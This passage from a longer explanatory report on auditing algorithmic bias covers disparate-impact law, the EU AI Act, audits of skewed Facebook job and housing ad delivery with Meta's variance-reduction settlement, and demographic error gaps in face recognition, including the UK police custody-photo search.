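*Mobley* and the New York audits are both based on the idea that a difference in outcomes matters even when nobody intended it. US lawyers call liability on this basis disparate impact. The Supreme Court accepted it in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), where the company required a high school diploma and test scores for its better jobs. These requirements excluded far more Black than white workers, and the company had not shown that they measured ability to do the work. Congress wrote the principle into the employment part of the Civil Rights Act in 1991.

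*Help Wanted, Screened by Algorithms*, an article from the University of Miami's law review, sets out the steps of a disparate-impact case. First, the applicant identifies a practice that has a statistically significant effect on a protected group. The employer can answer that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. The applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an alternative that would have met its needs with less effect on the group. A New York audit can help with the first step, but it does not address the other two.

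President Trump's Executive Order 14281 of April 2025 rejects the whole approach. It sets a federal policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability as far as possible and directs agencies to give its enforcement low priority. According to the order, the doctrine comes close to presuming discrimination wherever groups have different outcomes, even if the employer treated everyone by the same rule. The order also objects that the incentive to take race into account is contrary to equal treatment. The Office of Legal Counsel later criticised the same incentive.

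Supporters answer that a test of intent would miss most of the harm. An employer that buys a model may not know which patterns the model uses, and there may be no biased person to find. They add that employers can keep any requirement the job really needs. The AARP Foundation, the charitable arm of a large organisation for older Americans, argued in *Mobley* that the age law also allows these claims, according to Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit* (2026).

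The critics are right about the incentive, since the four-fifths rule is the obvious reason pymetrics looked at race while it built its models. It is less clear that this was unfair to anyone. The finished models did not use race, and if two models are equally good at identifying suitable workers, choosing the one that rejects fewer Black applicants does not hurt the employer. The objection is stronger when that model is less accurate. Employers seldom know which situation they are in because they lack records on the people they rejected.

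The burden of justification also seems more reasonable for this kind of software than for an ordinary job requirement. An employer can explain why it requires a driving licence, but if it rejects people because they pop balloons differently from its current staff, the correlation may be its only justification.

An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so people can still bring private claims. The law firm Fisher Phillips expects few or no new federal cases based on unequal effects, but more from state agencies and private applicants. Some states have strengthened their own laws. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against protected groups, and from using zip codes as a proxy for them.

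### The European Union's approach

The European Union's AI Act (2024) puts most of the responsibility on the provider, usually the company that develops the system, whereas New York's law puts it on the employer. The Act's list of high-risk systems includes software for recruiting, selecting and promoting people, as well as tools for targeting job adverts, which New York's law doesn't cover. A provider can argue that a listed system poses no significant risk, but not if the system profiles people, as software that scores applicants does. An employer therefore can't avoid the rules by giving the score slightly less weight.

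Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires providers to examine their training, validation and test data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. In EU law, unlawful discrimination includes indirect discrimination, which is similar to disparate impact. The data must also be relevant and sufficiently representative of the people the system is meant for. These duties apply to how the system is built, so a provider could find a shortage of women in the training records before any employer used the model. But the Act sets no maximum gap between groups, and for hiring software the provider generally checks its own compliance and does not have to publish impact ratios.

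The Act also addresses missing demographic data. European privacy law restricts the use of sensitive information such as ethnic origin and health, which makes bias hard to measure. As adopted in 2024, the Act lets providers of high-risk systems process such information where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice. They must also restrict access to the information, keep it from other parties and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The permission does not oblige applicants to reveal anything, so a provider may still have too few records to test.

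These duties were due to apply to hiring software from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting a standard on managing bias, prEN 18283, to help providers meet them. If the European Commission formally recognises the finished standard, the law will presume that providers who follow it comply with the duties it covers.

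## Facebook adverts that reached men and women unequally

A New York bias audit covers people who have already applied for a job. Software also affects who hears about the job, because platforms such as Facebook choose which users see each advert. An employer can ask Facebook to show a vacancy to adults of both sexes and still reach an audience that is 90% men.

### How an advert finds its audience

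An advertiser on Facebook supplies the text, image and link, describes the audience it wants, and sets a budget and an objective, such as getting as many clicks as possible. Whenever Facebook has a space to fill on someone's screen, it runs an auction among the adverts whose audience includes that person. It usually bids on the advertiser's behalf, and the highest bid does not always win. Facebook ranks the adverts by total value, according to Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*:

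total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that a user will do what the advertiser wants. Suppose Facebook bids $2 per click for a lumberjack vacancy and predicts that 3% of men and 1% of women will click. Ignoring the advert's quality, it is worth 6 cents when the user is a man and 2 cents when the user is a woman. If the best rival advert is worth 4 cents for everyone, the vacancy wins every auction for a man and none for a woman. In practice, rival adverts vary in value, so audiences are less skewed than this, but an auction can still turn a moderate difference in predicted interest into a very large difference in who sees the job.

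Prices can also skew an advert's audience. If other advertisers pay more to reach women, an advert with a small budget will lose more auctions for women than for men, whatever it advertises.

### Buying adverts to test the system

In 2019, when the US housing department accused Facebook of discriminatory advertising, the company replied that there was "no evidence" that its delivery system played a role. Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) presented evidence that it did in *Discrimination through optimization*. They spent more than $8,500 on hundreds of adverts, using only the tools and statistics available to any advertiser.

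Their main method was to run several adverts at the same time, with the same target audience and budget, and compare who saw them. The number of women online and the prices other advertisers will pay to reach them should affect all the adverts equally, so a difference between the audiences suggests that Facebook handles the adverts differently depending on their content. The method resembles the paired tests used on language models, except that the auditor changes the advert instead of a person's name.

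To measure the effect of budget, the researchers ran one advert with daily budgets from $1 to $50. Men made up more than 55% of the people who saw it at the lowest budgets and less than 45% at the highest. The researchers kept the budget fixed in the later experiments.

An advert's content had a much larger effect on who saw it. An advert about bodybuilding reached an audience that was over 75% men, and one about cosmetics reached an audience that was over 90% women. When the adverts had only a web link and a blank image, men made up 48% of the bodybuilding audience and 40% of the cosmetics audience. Adding the text and headline changed little, but adding the image produced nearly the whole gap.

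The researchers then made similar stereotyped images 98% transparent, so that people saw only a white square but the file still contained the picture. When they targeted all US adults, the audience was about 60% men for the invisible "male" images and about 45% men for the invisible "female" ones. Users could not have reacted to pictures they couldn't see, so Facebook's software must have been analysing the images and predicting who would be interested.

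Facebook reports the sex of the people who see an advert but not their race. To measure race, the researchers used North Carolina's voter records, where most voters state their race. They uploaded lists of white voters from one set of media markets and Black voters from another, so the viewer's location indicated their race. About 10% of the showings were outside these areas and could not be classified.

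The team advertised 11 kinds of job, each with five different pictures, to the same target audience for 24 hours. Of the users the lumber adverts reached, over 90% were men and over 70% were white. Of those the janitor adverts reached, over 65% were women and over 75% were Black. In the most extreme cases, 85% of the users reached by an advert for supermarket cashiers were women, and 75% of those reached by one for taxi drivers were Black.

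The audiences for housing adverts differed by race but little by sex. Black users made up between 51% and 72% of the audience, depending on the property. Their share was also near the top of that range for a neutral advert that linked to Google, even though the researchers had uploaded equal numbers of Black and white voters. An uneven audience is therefore weak evidence of bias on its own, because one group may use Facebook more or be easier to match to accounts. The evidence of bias comes from differences between adverts that ran together.

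### Separating skew from qualifications

Facebook could respond to an audit that compares adverts for lumberjacks and cashiers by saying that more men than women are qualified to be lumberjacks. US law lets employers aim adverts at qualified people, so this could be a valid defence. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, largely addressed this problem by pairing jobs that require similar qualifications at employers whose workforces differ by sex.

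| Job | Employer or industry with fewer women | Employer or industry with more women |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's (2% of drivers) | Instacart (over 50% of drivers) |
| Software engineer | Nvidia (19% of all staff) | Netflix (35% of technical staff) |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive (17.9% in car dealerships) | Reeds Jewelers (62% in jewellery shops) |

Someone who can deliver pizza can generally deliver groceries, so a platform that considers only qualifications should show adverts for both jobs to about the same mix of men and women. The researchers ran each of the three pairs of adverts on Facebook and LinkedIn with three different audiences, for nine comparisons per platform. Each advert had a $50 budget and received at least 340 impressions, or showings. The study cost nearly $5,000.

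On Facebook, all nine comparisons showed a statistically significant difference that matched the gender skew of the existing workforce. The Domino's advert reached proportionally more men, and the Instacart advert reached proportionally more women. On LinkedIn, eight comparisons showed no significant difference, and the ninth showed a slight skew in the opposite direction to the workforce.

The LinkedIn result is weaker evidence of fairness than it looks. LinkedIn does not report viewers' sex, so the researchers inferred it from county, using the same method as for race in the earlier study. LinkedIn also hides counties where very few people saw an advert, which excluded 31% to 44% of impressions in the audience for which the paper gives figures. In one driver comparison, women made up 54% of the classifiable impressions for Instacart and 49% for Domino's. This gap was not significant, because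 with so few impressions it would have had to reach about 6.5 percentage points. The gaps on Facebook were far clearer, with z-scores of 11 or more for the sales jobs.

The researchers had asked Facebook to show these adverts to people likely to take an action, such as applying, so Facebook could argue that it was doing what the advertiser wanted. They therefore repeated the Facebook tests with the objective of showing each advert to as many people as possible. The gaps shrank, but seven of the nine comparisons were still significant. So the employer's choice of objective can increase the skew, but it isn't the only cause.

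Pairing jobs does not rule out differences in interest between men and women. Women may be more likely to click on an advert for Instacart than on one for Domino's, and Facebook may have predicted that correctly. Whether this would excuse Facebook is a legal question. Even if the prediction was correct, a woman who would have applied to Domino's can still miss the advert, and neither she nor Domino's would know.

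Researchers with only black-box access could establish that Facebook's delivery system caused the skew in these adverts, but not which data the system used or how it had learned the pattern. Ali and colleagues warn that their lumberjack adverts may not be typical of all lumberjack adverts. Measuring how often real employers' adverts reach skewed audiences would require records that only the platform has. The audits' results also depend on the delivery statistics that Facebook and LinkedIn choose to report.

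### The settlement and what Meta had to measure

The US Justice Department sued Meta, Facebook's parent company, over housing adverts on 21 June 2022, and a court approved a settlement six days later. According to the department's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms*, Meta paid $115,054, the maximum penalty under the Fair Housing Act. It also stopped offering housing advertisers a tool that found people who resembled a chosen group of users, and agreed to build a Variance Reduction System (VRS) to make advert delivery more even by sex and race.

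For each housing advert, the system compares two audiences. The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's criteria and has seen any advert on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. The actual audience is the people who saw this advert. Meta calculates each group's share of the impressions in both audiences, and the variance is half the sum of the differences:

variance = ½ × Σ |eligible share − delivered share|

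If men account for 50% of the eligible impressions but 40% of the advert's actual impressions, the shares of men and women each differ by 10 points, so the variance is 10%. Meta would have to move 10% of the advert's impressions from women to men to match the eligible audience. If men instead received 90% of the impressions, the variance would be 40%.

Meta and the Justice Department agreed on how many housing adverts had to stay within limits of 10% and 5%. For race, the calculation uses four groups: Black, Hispanic, white and everyone else.

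| Maximum variance | Adverts with 300 or more impressions | Adverts with 1,000 or more impressions |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 90.2% | 91.7% |
| Sex, 5% | 78.3% | 84.5% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 80.1% | 81.0% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 56.8% | 61.0% |

While an advert runs, the system repeatedly measures the advert's variance and raises or lowers the bid for particular users. In the lumberjack example, Facebook would have to raise the bid for women from $2 to more than $4 to beat the rival advert. A model chooses whether to raise or lower the bid, using the latest variance figures and a numerical summary of what Meta knows about the user. It does not receive anyone's sex or race, but it has learned from past adverts which adjustments reduce the variance.

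The consulting firm Guidehouse checked the results as an outside reviewer. Meta proposed and paid the firm, and the Justice Department consented to the choice. Guidehouse recalculated the variance of every housing advert in the first reporting period and published five reports between June 2023 and October 2024. Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) reports that Guidehouse confirmed the company had met the agreed standards.

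That confirmation was limited by the data Guidehouse used. The settlement required Meta to provide any information needed to verify compliance, and the court could resolve disputes about this, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's January 2023 press release, *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*. But Imana and colleagues found that Guidehouse worked from totals that Meta supplied for each advert. It ran no adverts of its own and received no information on costs. It could detect mistakes in Meta's arithmetic, but had little means of detecting mistakes in the underlying counts.

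### Testing the remedy from outside

In the same 2025 study, the researchers ran their own test, using identical adverts with and without a housing label, because Meta applies the system to any advert that the advertiser labels as housing. The adverts were for other things, such as a hair product, golf and two universities, because an unlabelled housing advert would have broken Meta's rules. Six adverts, three audiences, and separate tests for race and sex made 36 pairs. Each advert cost $20 and ran for a day.

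The system reduced racial variance as intended, from above 10% in all 18 race tests to below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. Variance by sex needed less correction because it was already below 5% in 15 of the 18 tests.

Outsiders cannot see the eligible audience, so the researchers estimated its makeup by averaging the results of the adverts that ran with the system on. This makes those adverts look close to the target almost by definition. But a separate check supports the estimate. Black users made up about 43% of the accounts Facebook matched to the uploaded lists, close to the 42% average among the adverts.

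On average, however, the labelled adverts reached 9.8% fewer people, and reaching each thousand people cost 12% more. In four of six tests of the advert for the hair product, which Facebook otherwise showed mainly to Black women, the gap narrowed but the number of people reached fell in both groups.

When the researchers split the same $20 equally among four separate adverts, one each for Black men, Black women, white men and white women, they usually reached more people in every group than with Meta's system. However, to do this for ordinary advertisers, Facebook would have to sort users by estimated race, and critics of disparate-impact law object to that kind of explicit use of race.

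Meta could also meet the settlement's targets and still deliver adverts unequally. Variance counts impressions instead of people, so an advert that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times has a variance of zero by sex if the eligible audience is evenly split. The targets also give every advert equal weight. Up to 19% of the larger adverts can have a variance above 10% for race, and these could be the ones that most people see. In a sample of 32,867 political adverts, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of all impressions. There is no evidence that Meta exempted its biggest housing adverts, but the reviewer's totals could have been used to check.

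For job adverts, the system seems to do much less. The settlement required Meta to use it only for housing adverts, but Meta said it would also use it for employment and credit. The civil rights lawyer Peter Romer-Friedman told ProPublica that removing algorithmic bias had always been "a question of will", not feasibility. Imana and colleagues tested the extension by labelling the hair advert in different ways. With no label, 60% to 65% of its impressions went to Black users. That share fell to 43% or 44% when the advert was labelled as housing, but stayed at 55% to 60% when it was labelled as employment or credit, outside the 10% limit that applies to most housing adverts. Meta had not published any targets for job adverts. The test used only one advert, repeated with three audiences, so the result may not apply to real vacancies.

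Court oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026, and it is unclear whether Meta has kept the system running at the same standard since. Researchers could find out by repeating the paired adverts. The original 36 pairs cost at most $1,440 in advertising.

### Estimating race from a name and an address

The settlement's figures refer to "estimated race" because Meta does not have most users' race on record. It estimates race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines how common a surname is in each group with where members of each group live.

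Suppose that 60% of people with a certain surname belong to group 1 and 40% to group 2. The person lives in an area that contains 0.1% of all the people in group 1 and 0.3% of all the people in group 2. BISG multiplies the two figures for each group, which gives 60 × 0.1 = 6 for group 1 and 40 × 0.3 = 12 for group 2. It then divides each result by the total of 18, so the probabilities are 33% for group 1 and 67% for group 2. The surname alone pointed to group 1, but the address reversed the estimate. In symbols, for a group g:

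P(g | surname, area) = P(g | surname) × P(area | g) / Σ

where Σ is the sum of the same product over all groups. The calculation assumes that, within each group, people's surnames are unrelated to where they live.

Meta assigns a person to the most likely group if the probability that they belong to it is at least 50%. It would count this person as a member of group 2, although that assignment has a one-in-three chance of being wrong.

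BISG often mislabels people's race. In *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024) applied it to 100,000 North Carolina voters whose race was known. At the 50% threshold, 47% of the people it labelled Black were white, and another 3% belonged to other groups. Of those it labelled white, 14% were Black.

Errors of this size make real gaps look smaller because they mix the groups together. For example, an advert might reach 8.7% of Black people and 11.3% of white people, a gap of 2.6 percentage points. If half of the people labelled Black are actually white, and 14% of those labelled white are actually Black, the advert will appear to reach 10.0% of Black people and 10.9% of white people. The measured gap is then only 0.9 points, about a third of the true one.

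In simulations of adverts targeting 10,000 people, the researchers found that an ordinary significance test could miss the skew even when a Black person was only about 60% as likely as a white person to see the advert. They propose measuring the error rates on people whose race is known and using them to correct the counts before testing. They also suggest a stricter threshold where possible. Raising the threshold to 70% reduced the share of white people among those labelled Black from 47% to 38%, but a stricter threshold also excludes people whose names and addresses are less informative, so the auditor needs a larger list.

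The study assumes that delivery depends on people's true race and not on the mistakes in the labels, so in its analysis the errors always shrink the gap. This assumption may not hold if, for example, the system responds to neighbourhood. It might then treat a white person in a mostly Black area much like that person's neighbours, and BISG would probably mislabel the same person. Earlier work on Uber users, which the paper cites, found that estimated race could make disparities look smaller or larger than they were.

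Meta's reported variance by race may therefore be too low, though the size of the error is unknown. The North Carolina figures come from one state, and Meta's calculation differs from a comparison of paired adverts. Guidehouse accepted the 50% threshold as standard practice after testing its effects on synthetic data. Meta also adds random noise to its counts to protect users' privacy but has not disclosed how much, so an outsider whose results differ from Meta's cannot easily tell whether the noise caused the difference.

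### Decisions in the Netherlands and France

The American settlement did not help job seekers in other countries, and Meta planned to extend it to job adverts in the United States only. The same kind of skew occurs in Europe. Imana and colleagues noted in 2021 that the research group AlgorithmWatch had replicated the 2019 findings with European audiences. That year the campaign group Global Witness bought job adverts on Facebook in the United Kingdom without targeting either sex. Men made up 96% of the people who saw its advert for mechanics, and women 95% of those who saw its advert for nursery nurses.

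Global Witness ran similar tests in other countries and, with women's rights groups, complained to the equality bodies in the Netherlands and France. In February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta had indirectly discriminated by sex in how it showed job adverts to Dutch users. France's Défenseur des droits reached a similar conclusion about French users in October 2025. Indirect discrimination can be unintentional, so the complainants did not have to prove that Meta wanted men to see the mechanics' jobs.

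Meta disagreed with the French decision. It had earlier said in its defence that it does not let employers target job adverts by sex. That rule does not address the skew in these tests, which arose without any such targeting. Neither body's decision is legally binding, so forcing Meta to change how it delivers the adverts would take a court order.

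## Face recognition that errs more often on some groups

A tester can know in advance whether two photographs show the same person, which makes face recognition easier to audit than a fraud or hiring model, whose labels come from someone's past decisions. Even so, British police kept using a system for more than a year after their chiefs learned that it was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women and Black people.

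### From a photograph to a match

Face recognition software finds the face in a picture and lines it up, usually by the position of the eyes. A neural network, a model with millions of adjustable numbers, then converts the image into a list of perhaps 512 numbers called an embedding. No single number in the list has a plain meaning, such as the width of the nose. Training on many photos of many people adjusts the network until photos of the same person give similar lists and photos of different people give dissimilar ones.

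A common measure of similarity treats each list as an arrow and takes the cosine of the angle between the two:

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top line multiplies the lists number by number and adds the results, and |a| is the length of the arrow. With lists of only two numbers, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) have a similarity of 0.96, while (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0) have a similarity of 0.6. At a threshold of 0.9, the software would treat the first pair as the same person and the second as different people. With a higher threshold, the software makes fewer false matches but misses more true ones.

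A phone compares its user's face with one stored face, but a police search compares a picture with every face in a database, so each extra face adds another chance of a false match.

### Why one threshold treats groups differently

A network learns the distinctions that help it tell apart the people in its training images. If few of them are Black women, learning to tell Black women apart does little to improve its results, and their embeddings can cluster together. Two strangers from that group then get higher similarity scores than two strangers from a well-represented group. The network also has fewer examples of how age and lighting change these faces, so it may miss more true matches. A British government advisory group on biometrics warned that under-representation could mean bias "feeds forward" into use, according to *Use of facial recognition tech 'dangerously irresponsible'*.

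Suppose the scores for pairs of strangers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both groups, but average 0.3 in group A and 0.4 in group B. At a threshold of 0.8, about 3 in 10 million pairs of strangers in group A match falsely, compared with 3 in 100,000 in group B. The 0.1 difference in averages makes the false match rate 110 times as high in group B. If the software compares a person with 10,000 strangers from their own group, the chance of at least one false match is 0.3% in group A and 27% in group B (treating the comparisons as independent).

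A separate threshold for each group could equalise these rates, but the software would then have to sort people by race. Training on more varied images avoids the need for sorting, but it can't supply detail missing from a badly exposed photo of dark skin.

### The Gender Shades audit

The best-known early evidence concerned a related task, guessing a person's sex from a photo. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested commercial software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (Face++). Most people in existing test sets were light-skinned. In one set, darker-skinned women made up 4.4% of the people, so a 20% error rate for them would add less than one percentage point to the overall error rate.

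The researchers therefore built a more balanced set from official photos of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They labelled skin on a six-point scale that dermatologists use, then split the scale into lighter and darker halves. The table gives the share of people whose sex each product got wrong. The last column comes from a follow-up test in August 2018.

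| | Lighter men | Lighter women | Darker men | Darker women | Darker women, follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.0% | 1.7% | 6.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 0.8% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 0.3% | 7.1% | 12.0% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested | 22.5% |

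Differences in photo quality between the countries could have produced some of the gap, but the gap remained when the researchers looked at South Africa alone.

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) tested whether companies improved their systems after an earlier audit publicly named them. All three named companies had released new versions and cut their error rates on darker-skinned women by 18 to 30 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named, did worse than all three. This is good evidence that the named companies responded, but weaker evidence that they improved more than the others, because nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos on these photos the first time. The named companies also knew what kind of test they had failed, and may have improved more on portraits like those in the test than on everyday pictures.

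### NIST's standing tests

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) avoids both problems. Developers submit their software, and NIST runs it on images the developers never see and publishes the results under their names. Developers can submit new versions, so successive results show whether a product has improved.

Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people for their 2019 study of demographic effects, *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3*. False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while rates of missed matches usually differed by less than a factor of three. On good-quality application photos, false matches were most common for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common for Eastern Europeans. They were also more common for women than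 for men.

Some algorithms developed in China did not have raised false match rates for East Asian faces. That fits the explanation that the gaps come from the training images, although NIST did not examine what the developers had trained on. A few of the most accurate search algorithms showed no detectable difference in false matches between groups, so large gaps were avoidable even in 2019.

More recent results for one-to-one comparison are less encouraging. With the system that ranked first in March 2025, false positives were 358 times as common among West African women older than 65 as among Eastern European men between 35 and 50. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), from a company that sells face comparison software, attributes this figure to the Federation of American Scientists. It doesn't name the test, but the groups match those in NIST's running results. The ratio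 isn't directly comparable to the factors reported in 2019 because it compares the worst and best of dozens of groups. It also doesn't show how common the errors are. If the lower rate were one in ten million, the higher one would be about one in 28,000, which is negligible for unlocking a phone but a serious problem in a search of millions of faces.

### The British search of custody photos

Police across the United Kingdom can search about 19 million custody photos in the Police National Database. Officers upload a picture of an unknown person, such as a still from CCTV or a doorbell camera, and face recognition software returns a list of the most similar faces. According to the *Summary* (2025) by the Home Office, which provides the database, a trained operator and then an investigating officer must review the results by eye and look for other evidence. Forces ran about 25,000 searches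 a month.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), which the Home Office published that December, tested the database's algorithm, made by Cognitec. The laboratory photographed 401 volunteers, mainly actors, extras and police cadets, and searched for them among about 180,000 real custody photos. It ran 3,513 searches with the person's own photo in the database and 3,914 without it.

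With no threshold, the algorithm ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. It had trouble with searches for people who weren't in the database. The table gives the detection rate, the share of searches for people in the database that found them, and the false positive rate, the share of searches for people not in the database that returned somebody else.

| Threshold | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
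|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate, everyone | 91.9% | 97.4% | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| False positive rate, everyone | 0.0% | 0.2% | 2.7% | 13.1% | 32.6% |
| White men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 8.4% |
| White women | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 14.9% |
| Asian men | 0.0% | 0.4% | 5.3% | 15.8% | 38.6% |
| Asian women | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 20.9% | 48.0% |
| Black men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 26.8% |
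| Black women | 0.0% | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate for Black women is about 100 times that for white women. The exact ratio is unreliable because the test included only 60 Black women and the rate for white women is close to zero, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance. At 0.70, the ratio falls to about five, while the gap grows from 10 percentage points to 57. The overall rate of 5.5% for Black people at 0.80 combines very different rates for men and women.

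A threshold of 0.90 eliminated false positives but made detection unequal. The algorithm found 98% of Asian people, 91% of white people and 87% of Black people. A missed match rarely harms a suspect, though it could matter when police are trying to identify a missing or dead person.

False positives harm someone in the database, not the person in the uploaded picture. The person wrongly matched is usually of the same sex and ethnicity as the person pictured, and may become a suspect. The laboratory estimated who these people would be if police searched for each group in proportion to its share of arrests. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women would be 9% of the wrong top-ranked candidates, although they accounted for about 1% of the arrests used in the estimate. Asian men would be 27% of these candidates, compared with 7% of arrests, and white men would be 29%, compared with 69% of arrests.

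These rates will not carry over exactly to real searches, because the test database held equal numbers of each group and the real one is about 100 times larger. If the real database's makeup resembles those arrests, it contains roughly six times as many Black women as the test database did and more than 80 times as many white women. At the same threshold, both groups would probably have more false matches than in the test, and the ratio between them would be smaller.

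### What police knew, and the threshold they chose

Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 from a review by the laboratory. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the decision a month later.

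On the laboratory's photos, raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.85 removes nearly all the false positives and lowers detection by only 2.4 points. If the same is true of police pictures, almost all the matches that disappeared were wrong. But a blurred CCTV still can get a low score even against the right person, so forces may have lost real leads too. Wilding and Boffey do not report how many of the lost matches were correct, and the case for reversing the decision depends on that number.

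The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell the reporters which threshold was in use, but the Home Office states in its summary that at the police setting the algorithm found the right person in over 99% of the test searches. In the laboratory's results, the algorithm reached 99% only at thresholds of about 0.80 or below. At those thresholds, at least one in ten test searches for a Black woman who was not in the database returned someone else. This is hard to reconcile with the Home Office's description of the bias as arising "in a limited set of circumstances".

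The ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) reports that the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police.

### The replacement algorithm

Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's face recognition, asked whether the technology becomes useful only if its users accept racial and gender bias. A better algorithm may remove much of that trade-off. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) tested the system the Home Office had bought as a replacement, using the same volunteers. On Idemia's scale, which differs from Cognitec's, true matches scored at least 3,981 and strangers at most 3,051. Any threshold between those scores gave no false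 matches or missed matches for any group.

The old gap reappeared in a weaker form when the laboratory set the threshold too low. At a setting where 5% of all searches for people not in the database returned a false match, the rate was 9.1% for Black women and 3.2% for white women, though the differences by ethnicity and sex were not statistically significant.

A perfect score on 401 people also doesn't rule out errors in a larger group. If 5% of Black women were prone to false matches at the chosen threshold, a sample of 60 Black women would include none of those prone to false matches about one time in 20. In a database 100 times larger, the most similar stranger will tend to score higher, which could close the gap between the two sets of scores.

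The Home Office planned to test the new algorithm in early 2026. It is unclear whether police searches now use it. In November 2026 the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, still described the algorithm as more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, so police were presumably still using the old one at the time of the inspection.

### What a benchmark can and can't reveal

The British case shows the value of a test that no single buyer controls. The Home Office commissioned the laboratory's work, and the public learned of the bias more than a year after police chiefs did. NIST, by contrast, publishes results for all the developers that take part, so a police force can look up a product's errors by group before buying it, and competitors can see what is achievable. Few other kinds of AI have such a shared test.

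The laboratory has some of the same advantages because it reuses one set of volunteers, and it has also tested software from NEC and Corsight on them, which lets police compare products directly. But Idemia's software had a perfect result, so this set of photos can no longer show whether another product is better, and a standing benchmark has to keep adding harder images to avoid this problem.

Even then, it can't replace a test under local conditions. The Metropolitan and South Wales forces already knew from NIST that their algorithm performed well, according to the Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology*, but still commissioned the laboratory to study how it worked in police use. In most of that study's pictures, the volunteers looked towards a decent camera. The HMICFRS inspectors found officers uploading blurred images and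 images with several faces, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which draws on the Guardian. The database photos can be poor too. In Scotland, a "sizeable portion" of custody images from 2019 to 2024 were unusable for forensic face recognition, according to Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches*. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review* found that almost 98% of searches there produced no match or lead.

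Local settings can also undo a good result, because the same algorithm may be fair at one threshold and biased at another. American regulators banned a retailer for five years from using face recognition in its shops, partly because false positives were more common in shops serving mainly Black and Asian communities. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes that case and reports at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026. Most of the people wrongly matched or arrested were not white, but one was a white grandmother from Tennessee who spent nearly six months in jail.

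Those arrests also required an officer to accept the match. British police rely on human review as their main safeguard, but the laboratory did not test it. This check is weaker than it seems because the software picks the closest faces out of millions, so a wrong candidate is likely to look like the suspect. HMICFRS found that some investigators who were told to treat matches as leads did not know that matches were not evidence. Others made too few further enquiries. British forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, but nobody knows how many people they had questioned after a wrong match.

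The searches have become more common. In 2025 HMICFRS urged forces to "fully exploit" them, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*. CaraComp, citing the inspection, reports that forces ran 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026 and that 74% returned at least one possible match. The inspectors also found custody photos that forces should have deleted, so people who should no longer be in the database can still be falsely matched.

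A week before the inspectorate's report, the government promised a new law. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) proposes an independent body with powers to monitor compliance and enforce standards. To measure how often searches mislead police, that body would need a record of each search, the threshold used and whether the match was correct. Jasleen Chaggar of the campaign group Big Brother Watch says that police are not logging their use of the system, so people could become suspects without learning why.

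## Language models that judge job applicants

Hiring software can't be checked against known correct answers, as face recognition can, because nobody can say for certain who deserves an interview. Auditors of language models, the general-purpose text systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, therefore mostly test whether a model's judgement of an application changes when only the applicant's name does. The best-known study, from 2024, found a strong preference for white-associated names. Most tests of newer models have found smaller gaps, often in favour of Black and female applicants.

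### From a CV to a judgement

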